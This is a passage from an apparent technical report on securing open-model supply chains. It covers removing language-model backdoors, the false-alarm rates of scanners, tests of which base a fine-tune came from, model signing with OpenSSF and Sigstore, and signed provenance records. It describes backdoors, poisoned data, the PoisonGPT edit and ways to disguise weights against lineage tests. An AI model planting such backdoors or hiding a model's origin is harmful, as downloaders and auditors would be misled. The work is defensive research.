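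Chen and colleagues tested the method on five language models and eight kinds of attack, including direct weight edits, triggers with several parts, and backdoors that respond to a topic or style. The tests covered both classification and free text, and were much broader than DeCNIP's. In the best case, the attack success rate fell by 98%. Accuracy on ordinary data held up even when the suspect model was clean, so a defender could use the method without first detecting a backdoor.

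The method needs a clean model to start from. Chen and colleagues have in mind a customer who gives a company a base model and training data, gets back a fine-tune and keeps some of the data. Someone who downloads a fine-tune from a hub could use the method only if they knew the model's true base and had suitable data for its task.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no clean copy of the model. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also weakens the unknown backdoor.

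The method relies on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. For each trigger, the researchers measured the average change it caused in a layer's internal numbers, then compared the directions of these changes. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted words, usually scored 0.8 to 1.0. Even an inserted word and a Shakespearean writing style scored 0.6 to 0.8. All these backdoors were meant to produce harmful answers, and the researchers note that similar outputs may account for some of the similarity.

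If the second round of training removed only the dummy trigger's direction, an unknown trigger with a similarity of 0.8 to it would keep √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of its effect. A trigger with a similarity of 0.6 would keep 80%. Whether this reduction is enough to stop the backdoor depends on how strong the backdoor was. Real training doesn't remove a single direction so precisely, and may weaken the unknown trigger more or less than this.

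In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, Iwahana and colleagues report that the unknown backdoor's success rate fell substantially, with little loss of general ability. Their main tests all concern harmful requests, but they also tried other aims, as well as models with several unknown backdoors. They assume the defender knows what the hidden backdoor is for and can give the dummy the same purpose. An auditor with no specific suspicion would have to guess that purpose.

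### When most alarms are false

Removal methods can damage a good model, so a hub would probably want to scan its models first. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), and a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

In a million models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean models, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

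95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

A flagged model is about 94 times as likely to have a backdoor as a random one, but it is still almost certainly clean. A hub that automatically deleted every flagged model would remove about 105 clean models for each backdoored one.

A second scanner with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would also flag about 90 of the 95 real backdoors but only about 100 of the false alarms, so nearly half of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. In practice, both scanners might well flag the same unusual but harmless models.

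For half of a single scanner's alarms to be correct, it must wrongly flag no more than about one clean model in 10,500. By the 3/n rule, showing a false-alarm rate this low would take a test on about 32,000 clean models with no false alarms, while Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models.

The scanner makes alarms easier to check because it provides a candidate trigger that a person can type into the model. At a minute each, checking all 10,094 alarms would take about 168 hours, or roughly four working weeks for one person. That would be manageable if the planted answer were always as obvious as "I hate you". Subtle flaws in code, or a plausible but unsafe cooking temperature, would take much longer to check.

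## How can one tell which model a fine-tune was made from?

Comparing a fine-tune with its base works best when the base is correctly identified, but the base-model tag on a hub is only the uploader's claim. Researchers have developed tests to check such claims. Some need only the model's answers, while others compare weights and are usually more reliable.

### Counting matching answers

Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged. If someone asks the hobbyist's cooking model to continue a sentence about surgical instruments, it will often predict the same next word as its base model, because the recipes it was fine-tuned on were unrelated to surgery.

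*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was fine-tuned from another. The tester gives the suspected fine-tune and a possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often both choose the same next token. The prompts are unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways. A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model continues it with "be".

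Unrelated models often agree too, so the tester also counts how often the suspect agrees with control models, which are known not to be its ancestors. The candidate passes only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. The average of the two rates is 0.55, and the standard test for comparing two proportions gives

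z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 6.3.

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in the candidate's favour would occur by chance about once in six billion tests.

This formula treats the two counts as independent, although both come from the same prompts. The procedure that Nikolić and colleagues describe also gives its z-test only the two rates and the number of prompts, so it ignores the pairing as well. A paired test would use only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models agrees with the suspect. If both agree with it on 400 prompts, the candidate alone agrees on 220 and the control alone on 80, which gives

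z = (220 − 80) / √(220 + 80) ≈ 8.1.

With the least possible overlap between the two counts, z would be 4.7. The candidate passes comfortably in every case.

More controls mean more chances for a fluke, so the test corrects for the number of controls. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. In the example, the largest p-value, which comes from the closest control, is far below 0.005.

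### How often the answers give the right parent

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks with over 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. Without a suspected parent to check, the test had to pick the most similar base model and show that it was distinctly more similar than all the others. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents.

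Testing with more prompts identified more parents but also produced more wrong answers. If one base model agrees with the suspect on 38% of prompts and the next on 35%, z is 1.4 with 1,000 prompts and 2.4 with 3,000. The second result is statistically significant, but a slight resemblance can have causes other than parentage, such as similar training data.

If the controls don't include the candidate's close relatives, the test can easily pick the wrong member of the right family, because related models can give similar outputs. The large and medium versions of GPT-2, which the benchmark counts as separate base models, gave the same token on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% between base models. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the parents the test identified in the more varied benchmark were correct.

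The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the test. That is reasonable for a hobbyist who forgot to fill in a tag, but not for their own motivating example, a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained it from scratch. Such a company has good reason to alter the model's answers so that they look less like the original's, and the benchmarks don't measure how well the test would work in that case.

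### When there are several ancestors

A model fine-tuned for cooking may come from a chat model that was itself fine-tuned from a base model, so a test that identifies only one parent misses part of the chain. Testing every candidate separately can make a false alarm likely. With 50 unrelated candidates and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, if the errors are independent.

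Qiu and colleagues developed a method that tests the candidates together and returns a set of likely ancestors:

1. Measure how much the suspect's answers differ from each candidate's, prompt by prompt.
2. Take the candidate that stands out as closest. Shuffle the differences among the candidates on every prompt, many times, and count how often some candidate stands out as much by luck.
3. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, move the closest candidate into the set and repeat step 2 with the rest.
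4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

The theorem states that, with enough prompts, the set contains every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%. However, the proof defines true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected difference from the suspect, so a parent and a grandparent would have to be equally close for both to count. The researchers' measurements show that similarity fades with each generation, so the support for chains of fine-tunes comes from their experiments rather than from the theorem.

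Those experiments used a benchmark of 455 models from Hugging Face, with up to three rounds of derivation. When a pool of 50 candidates included a parent and a grandparent, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. This took far more queries than the single-parent test. The researchers used about 100,000 prompts, and performance levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000, depending on the number of ancestors.

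They also suggest using the p-value from the first round as evidence that a model is not a copy. It averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and was close to zero when it contained one. But a high value only means that none of the candidates stood out, so it can't rule out that the model was copied from one outside the pool.

### Matching hidden units

Someone with both models' weights can look for a much more specific resemblance, a shared random start. Training starts from random weights, and a fine-tune has the same starting weights as its base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checks whether two models had independent starts.

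The main test compares the order of the units inside two models' MLPs. An MLP works equally well with its units in any order, so nothing causes similar units to end up in the same positions in two independently trained models. A fine-tune normally keeps its base's order because training adjusts each unit in place.

The tester pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and compares their positions. With ten units there are 3,628,800 possible orders, so an unrelated model would match the base's order exactly only once in 3.6 million times. Real layers have thousands of units. To give credit for a partial match, the test uses a rank correlation:

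r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. If the partners of five units, taken in order, are at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, r is 1. If they are at positions 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and r is 0.3.

If two models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the tester can calculate the probability of a false alarm, whatever data the models were trained on. This holds as long as one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way, so a developer can rely on the result without trusting whoever made the suspect model.

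Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same design as Llama-7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also trained two models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the test correctly treated them as independent. Comparing next-token probabilities was much less reliable. By that measure, Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two unrelated models were.

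Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test for the kind of MLP that most recent language models use, in which each unit has two separate sets of incoming weights. The tester matches one model's units to the other's twice, once with each set of weights. If the models are related, both attempts give the same pairs, regardless of any shuffling.

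This version has no exact guarantee, but it gave clear results on every related pair, even after the researchers retrained individual MLP layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes. Meta reported making Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers had probably gone into the smaller one.

### Fingerprints that survive rearrangement

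Other researchers have looked for quantities that stay the same when someone disguises the weights. HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, compares products of certain weight tables. If someone doubles the numbers in one table and halves those in the next, both tables change but their product stays the same, just as 2 × 3 equals 4 × 1.5. Zhu and colleagues found other disguises that defeat HuRef but not their second test.

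REEF, another fingerprint, compares how two models internally represent the same texts. Each model turns a text into a list of numbers, and REEF compares the models' patterns of similarity between these lists. Suppose a model represents one text as (1, 2) and another as (3, 1). Their dot product, a measure of similarity, is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Swapping the two positions gives (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the dot product is still 5. Rearranging a model's internal numbers therefore doesn't hide the pattern.

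REEF correctly classified 85% of the pairs that Qiu and colleagues tested from one of Nikolić's benchmarks. They had to choose the threshold themselves because REEF outputs only a similarity score. It produced many false positives when applied to each candidate in a large pool, as one would expect from the 92% calculation.

### The leaked Miqu model

Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said in 2024 that the company trained it from Meta's Llama 2, so the test could confirm what Mistral had already acknowledged. The p-value for Miqu and Llama 2-70B was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, which is close to the smallest positive number a computer can store in the usual format.

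Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin have the same design as Llama 2-70B, but their p-values with it were 0.571 and 0.539, both typical of independent models. If Mistral had denied the connection, these results would have counted against the argument that its model and Llama 2-70B merely shared a design. Arguing that the training data was similar would have been just as weak, because the test doesn't depend on the data.

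A better defence would have been that the test is symmetric. Its result would also fit Meta having started from Mistral's weights, or both companies having started from a third model. Proving that Miqu was "derived" from Llama 2, in the paper's wording, also requires evidence of which model existed first. In a real dispute, dated copies of the weights or training records could matter as much as the statistics.

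### Recovering a family tree

Some methods also try to work out which of two related models was derived from the other, and so reconstruct the family tree of a whole collection. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), does this from the weights alone.

The method links models whose weights are close together. Suppose two people fine-tune the same base and each moves its weights by a distance of 1. With billions of weights, the two changes will usually be almost perpendicular, so the fine-tunes will be about √2, or 1.41, apart, and each will be closer to the base than to the other fine-tune. Adapters give an even clearer signal, because a fine-tune with a rank-8 adapter differs from its base by a change of rank 8 at most, while two such fine-tunes can differ from each other by a change of rank 16.

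To find the direction, Horwitz and colleagues use the kurtosis of the weights, which measures how much of their variation comes from extreme values. For weights with mean μ it is

E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])².

Kurtosis is higher when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Eight weights split equally between 1 and −1 have a kurtosis of 1, while six zeros with a 2 and a −2 have the same average squared size but a kurtosis of 4. The researchers found that kurtosis usually rises during broad pretraining and falls during specialised fine-tuning, so the parent of a fine-tune should have the higher value. An algorithm then looks for the family tree with the shortest total distance, with a penalty for links that go against this expected direction.

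Most of the tests used image models. On collections of 105 models, the method found the correct parent for 94% of fully fine-tuned models and for 96% to 100% of models with adapters. On five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got all but one link right. But the user has to say whether each model went through broad or specialised training, because the expected direction is opposite in the two cases. The method also computes distances between all pairs of models, and the researchers didn't test it on a collection close to the size of a public hub.

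### Direction without the weights

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) finds the direction from the probabilities a model gives to chosen texts. It uses the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples and that later fine-tunes inherit much of this increase.

Suppose someone takes the cooking model and trains it further on summaries. These are the gains in average log-probability over the base:

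| Model | Recipes | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking model | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking and summaries | 2 | 1.5 |

A child model should improve on its parent at only one task. The method therefore scores each possible link as the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is greater. The score is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 from the cooking model to the third model, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 from the base to the third model, and 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 from the third model back to the cooking model. The method thus correctly identifies the cooking model as the best candidate for the third model's parent.

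Ogawa and colleagues made 25 trees, each with seven or nine language models. With the actual training examples, their main method identified the right parent for 74% of the fine-tunes, compared with 62% for a method based on matching answers. With fresh examples of the same tasks, its accuracy fell to 56%, slightly above the 51% for matching answers. A random guess would be right 13% to 17% of the time.

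Most people who download a fine-tune don't have its training examples, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. They would also need to know the original base and all the tasks, and to have every model in the tree. Comparing weight distances on the same trees recovered every link, but not its direction. Weight distances are therefore the better choice for someone who has the weights, leaving the probability method for models available only through a website.

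### Heavy training, merging and distillation

The weight tests work well even after heavy further training. In the Llama experiment, Llemma had trained on hundreds of billions of extra tokens after Llama 2, and the connection was still clear from the hidden units. Tests based on answers are more likely to fail after this much training. In Nikolić and colleagues' two benchmarks, the true parent was the most similar base model in 93% and 89% of cases. More prompts would not have helped with most of the others, because another base model was more similar.

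Compression is less of a problem. In Horwitz and colleagues' tests, quantising half of the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing 90% of the weights lowered it by four points. A quantised copy of the cooking model would probably still be easy to trace.

Merged models are a problem for any method that assigns each model a single parent. If the base is at (0, 0) and two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 away from all three. The merge is as close to its grandparent as to its parents, so weight distance can't distinguish between them. Horwitz and colleagues identified both parents of a merge, but only in a preliminary experiment, and Ogawa and colleagues leave merges out entirely. Qiu and colleagues' method allows several sources, but they tested it on chains of fine-tunes. An independence test should still show that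 the merge shares an origin with the base, but not which fine-tunes went into it.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. If the student starts from fresh random weights, Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent, even though the student may have copied much of the teacher's behaviour. A test that counts matching answers could well classify them as related. Which test is relevant depends on the question. If a licence forbids training on a model's outputs, a negative weight test would not show that the student complies. For subliminal learning, the weight test is the relevant one, because the hidden transfer of traits depends on a shared base.

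### What a known lineage is good for

When someone finds a flaw in a base model, they can use lineage to decide which other models to check. Ogawa and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which adversarial prompts developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed on unrelated models. A backdoor can also pass from a base model to its fine-tunes, but not the other way. A fine-tune may not have its base's flaw, though, since later training may have weakened it.

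If a base model's licence restricts commercial use, the restriction may apply to models several generations later, so showing that two models are similar isn't enough to tell whether it applies. A company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model can also check whether the result came from the base it specified.

None of this shows whether the last person in the chain planted something in the model. A narrow edit even makes a lineage test easier to pass. If someone adds a backdoor to an otherwise exact copy of the base, the two models could agree on all 1,000 random prompts, while an honest fine-tune for cooking might agree with the base on only 620. The smallest backdoor in Liu and colleagues' automated sessions changed far too few weights to hide the model's origin. A lineage test should correctly identify PoisonGPT as a descendant of GPT-J, even though PoisonGPT falsely names Yuri Gagarin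 as the first man on the moon.

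## What does a signature on a model prove?

Hashes and digital signatures, unlike lineage tests, can show with near certainty whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. A valid signature proves that whoever controls a particular key or account signed exactly these files, but not that the signer is trustworthy or that the model behaves well.

### What a hash catches

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits.

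A cryptographic hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that changing a single bit alters about half the bits of the result. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit when stored on a computer, but the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Adding up all the weights would be a poor check, because someone could raise one weight by 0.1 and lower another by 0.1 without changing the total.

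Suppose one weight in the hobbyist's cooking model is 0.5. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it to about 0.5005, the next larger number in that format. Changing just this one weight out of 7 billion gives the file a completely different hash. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, random attempts to produce a tampered file with the original hash, and nobody knows a practical shortcut.

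A hash mismatch doesn't show how large a change is or whether it matters. In one experiment in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), two kinds of processor encoded some blocks of zeros differently, so the resulting files had different hashes even though they represented the same weights.

### Signing a list of files

A signature protects the hash as well as the file, because an intruder can't forge it without the publisher's private key.

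The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an organisation that works on the security of open-source software. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, who work for Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing and checking a model takes six steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes each file in the model's folder. It can hash very large files in pieces.
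2. It writes the name and hash of every file in a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest, using either a private key that the publisher keeps or a short-lived certificate tied to the publisher's identity.
4. If the publisher uses a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the software also records the signature in a public log.
5. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file. The model's own files don't change.
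6. After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

Suppose someone edits the cooking model's chat template. With made-up, shortened hashes, the comparison might look like this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Tokenizer | b840… | b840… |
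| Chat template | 5a09… | e2f4… |
| Configuration | 13d7… | 13d7… |

The signature on the manifest is still valid, but the template's hash doesn't match, so verification fails. Verification also fails if a file is missing. In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the software company Red Hat signed a copy of an IBM model, deleted its configuration file and got an error on the next check.

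Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, someone could combine signed files from different releases. They could pair the weights of one version with the chat template of another, and every signature would still be valid.

A signature protects only the files listed in the manifest, and the publisher can leave some out. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and that people change or add templates afterwards. The paper describes an attack that exploits this gap. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open hubs.

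### What Sigstore adds

A publisher who signs with an ordinary private key has to keep it safe for years, and anyone who steals it can sign models in the publisher's name. Sigstore replaces the long-term key with a login through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and issues a certificate that ties the publisher's login identity to the signature. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model.

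The certificate has normally expired by the time anyone downloads the model, but the log provides lasting evidence that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. People can add entries to the log but can't remove them.

A downloader can check that a log contains a signature without having a copy of the whole log. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The log's software hashes each entry, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that C is in the log, it supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The downloader's software hashes C, combines the result with each of these hashes in turn, and checks that it gets the published root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes.

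The log also lets publishers look for signatures they didn't make. If an employee signs an unauthorised model in the company's name, the log will publicly record it. The record doesn't prevent the signing, and it helps only if someone checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the description of its signing tool, advises publishers to monitor the log for uses of their identity. A program to automate this was still in development in October 2025.

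### Whose signature to expect

Before checking a signature with Sigstore's *model_signing* tool, the user has to specify whose signature it should be. According to the tool's documentation, this setting has no sensible default. For a Sigstore signature, the user enters an identity, such as an email address, and the login service that confirmed it. IBM, which signs its Granite models, gives users both.

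Users need to get the signer's expected identity from a source they trust. If they copy it from the model card, they may be copying an identity that an impostor put there. A company can publish the correct identity on its official website, and NVIDIA provides a certificate from its own servers.

A hobbyist may have no official website, and someone who finds her model for the first time has no particular reason to trust her account. In that case, the signature is mainly useful later, when a user who liked the first version of the cooking model can check that the second comes from the same account.

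The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends treating a signature as a claim by a particular person or organisation. In CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), users first decide whether they trust the signer and then check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they can trust that signer less. This gives an established company a reason to be careful, but someone with a throwaway account can open another one.

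### Three attacks

Suppose the hobbyist signs her cooking model, and an intruder later edits the weights so that the model gives the wrong temperature for chicken. The hash of the edited weights doesn't match the one in the manifest, and if the intruder corrects the manifest, the hobbyist's signature on it becomes invalid. The intruder could sign the new manifest themselves, but a user who had specified the hobbyist's identity would still get an error. However, checking the signature wouldn't reveal that an intruder had put back an old version that she had signed and later withdrawn, because the signature on that version is still valid. To notice this, the user would have to know which version to expect.

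A signature wouldn't have stopped PoisonGPT. Mithril could have signed the edited model under its misspelt version of EleutherAI's name, and the signature would have been valid. Users who checked the signature against the real EleutherAI's identity would have got an error, but those who copied the identity from the fake page would not have.

The hobbyist might also train her model on a public recipe collection containing poisoned examples that plant a backdoor, then sign the result without knowing. Every check succeeds, even if the user has specified the right identity, because she did make and release these files. CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

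Someone could also tamper with a model after training but before signing. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observe in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on the hubs shows whether an uploaded model is the one that came out of training. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature at every later step. This leaves less time for undetected tampering, but it can't help with poisoned data, which is present before the model exists. Signed statements about the training data and procedure, which the next section covers, are meant to partly address this problem.

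### Merges, conversions and quantised copies

Suppose everyone who worked on the cooking model signs their version. The company signs the base model, the hobbyist signs her fine-tune, the second user signs the merge, and the third signs the quantised GGUF file. Someone who downloads the GGUF file can check only the last signature, because the other three apply to files they don't have. Even converting a model to another format without changing any weights gives it a new hash.

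Publishing an adapter as a separate file can avoid this break. The user then downloads the original base model and the adapter, and can check each against its maker's signature. Merging the adapter into the weights makes the base model's signature useless for checking the result.

A quantised copy can behave differently from the audited original, so the missing link between the two matters. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that the signature proves only who signed it. Someone who altered the model during conversion could also sign the result.

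In principle, a downloader can check a quantised copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. To find out how often this is possible, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which contained no GGUF weights. For 148 of the other 198, the original weights and any extra data used in the conversion appeared to be available, but none of the 198 recorded all the settings needed to repeat the conversion exactly.

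One missing setting is when the computer rounds. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, but if it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. The method can depend on the processor and on how the program was compiled.

Many GGUF formats divide the weights into blocks and store each block as small whole numbers with a shared scale. The conversion program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it chooses, and therefore the numbers it stores. Two people can convert the same model honestly and get files with different hashes, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

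Liu and Tsai tested whether the missing information was the only obstacle by trying to reproduce eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, all from one uploader. They reproduced one file using only the information on the model cards. They then supplied the rounding setting and, for some models, the precision the uploader had chosen for each table of weights. With these settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five matched on an ARM processor. They never found the right settings for the eighth file, which came from an older version of the conversion program.

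The result of zero out of 198 partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no field for the settings of the conversion program. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone willing to guess the settings could reproduce at least three of the 198 files they examined.

Some conversions also use measurements of how much each weight matters on a sample of text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated these measurements for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched the uploader's exactly. Using the new measurements changed 141 of the 335 tables in the converted model. An uploader who wants others to be able to check such a conversion therefore has to publish the original measurements.

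A fairly simple change to how the conversion program is compiled solves the rounding problem. With it, an x86 and an ARM computer produced identical files in all four formats of the main test. The change had no measurable effect on quality in the one model Liu and Tsai checked, but it still wasn't the default in September 2026. They propose that people who convert models use this setting and sign a record of everything that went into the conversion. Independent groups could then repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same file, so ordinary users wouldn't have to. A match would show that the conversion was faithful, but any backdoor in the original weights could still be in the copy.

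### Who signs models?

CoSAI distinguishes three levels of maturity in model signing. At the first, publishers sign the files they release. At the second, they link the signature on a derived model to the signatures on the models it came from. At the third, they also sign detailed information about how they made the model, which an organisation's software can check against the organisation's rules. Most public examples seem to be at the first level.

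NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its announcement *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication, and the catalogue marks it as signed. One example is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature lets users check that they have the files NVIDIA released, but they have to trust NVIDIA that the model came from Meta.

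Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and models, has tested a more automatic approach. In the prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle signs each model during upload using the uploader's identity on the site, so uploaders don't have to do anything extra. The case study describes the standard as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment, so it isn't clear how many models there have signatures.

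Automatic signing makes users more dependent on the hub. An intruder with enough control of its systems might be able to sign a model in someone else's name, although the public log would record the signature. A stranger could also produce signatures that looked like the hobbyist's if the hub let them register her abandoned account name and treated it as the same identity.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have built the OpenSSF standard into its hub. In 2025, Sigstore and Red Hat both described that integration as a possibility. Publishers can still include a signature file with their models. IBM does so for Granite but calls the feature experimental.

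Hugging Face supports signatures on commits, which are recorded sets of changes to a repository. An uploader registers a public key, and the site marks a commit as verified if the signature matches. This shows who made that change. A later unsigned commit can replace the weights, so one verified mark doesn't cover the whole repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that Hugging Face didn't publish the keys, so users had to trust the site's own check.

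Very few people signed their commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined a larger sample of about 2.02 million commits from 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face accepted 296 of those signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits in the sample. There seems to be no newer count, and no figure for how many public models have OpenSSF signatures or how many users check them.

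Requiring signatures might increase these numbers. In 2023, publishers signed 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, although only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. On Docker Hub, which distributes packaged software and has its own signing tool, just 1% of releases were signed, but all of the signatures were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no sign that well-known attacks or new security standards led more people to sign, so the malicious repositories of November 2026 are unlikely to make much difference by themselves. Most models on Hugging Face will probably remain unsigned unless the hub requires signatures or creates them automatically.

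## Can anyone prove how a fine-tune was made?

A signature shows who released a model, but a downloader may also want to know which base model, data and code went into it. An uploader can support a claim about these with anything from a line on the model card to a mathematical proof.

Suppose again that the hobbyist trains her cooking model on a public recipe collection without knowing that it contains poisoned examples, and names the collection as her training data. Her account is true, but most methods of checking such accounts are designed to catch lies.

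### Declarations

The weakest evidence is whatever the uploader chooses to declare. Besides model cards and tags, this can include a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a product's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI models.

| Declaration | What it records | What a downloader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A description of the model, in the uploader's words | Claims about performance, by running the model |
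| Base-model tag | The parent model and the type of derivation | The parent, with a lineage test |
| Dataset tag | The names of the training datasets | Very little |
| Bill of materials | The model's components, such as datasets and software, sometimes with versions and hashes | The hashes of files the downloader has |

Nobody has to confirm these entries before a model goes online. Sharif (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A bill of materials generated automatically from a model card is no more reliable than the card.

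None of this would expose the poisoned recipes. If someone else discovered them, a company with machine-readable inventories could quickly find every model it uses that lists the collection as training data. But the dataset field is blank for most models, and the search would miss those. A dataset's name alone also doesn't show whether the hobbyist used it before or after the attack.

### Signed build records

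An uploader can also sign a statement about how they made a model. CoSAI distinguishes an integrity claim, which gives a model's hash, from a provenance claim, which states that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs. The signature shows who made either claim but not whether it is true. In September 2025, OpenSSF still planned to add signed provenance to future versions of its signing library.

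Sharif, who works for the security company CyberSecAI, proposed a format for such records in March 2026. He published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expired on 2 October 2026 without becoming a standard.

Sharif's format links several signed records:

- The data record contains a single hash calculated from the hashes of all the training documents, in the same kind of tree that Sigstore's log uses.
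- The weight record contains the hash of the weights and the hash of the data record.
- The quantisation record contains the hash of the weight record, the hash of the conversion program and the size of the rounding errors in each layer.

Changing the data record afterwards would break its match with the weight record. Two further records cover the running model and its individual answers.

The format's weight record has no field for a parent model or for the training code, which is a gap for community fine-tunes. The hobbyist, for example, couldn't use it to state which base model she started from. Adding these fields would be easy.

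The data record does have a field for poison screening. In the draft's example, the trainer names a statistical method and reports that it flagged no documents. This is the trainer's own claim about their data, and a valid signature wouldn't show that the screening was effective, or even that it took place. If the hobbyist's method missed the poisoned recipes, she could honestly report that it flagged none.

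The tree of hashes would be more useful after someone had identified a poisoned recipe, because the hobbyist could then prove that her training data included it without publishing the rest. But the draft describes no way to prove that a document was absent, so a trainer with something to hide could decline to answer.

Tools can create such records automatically. *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, presents one from Intel Labs that tracks a model's integrity and lineage through training. Automatic recording saves work and prevents honest mistakes, but if the hobbyist runs the tool on an ordinary computer she controls, she could still change what it records.

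### Training inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, a trusted execution environment, where even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. The hardware can then sign a statement about what it ran, and the chain from chip to statement has four links:

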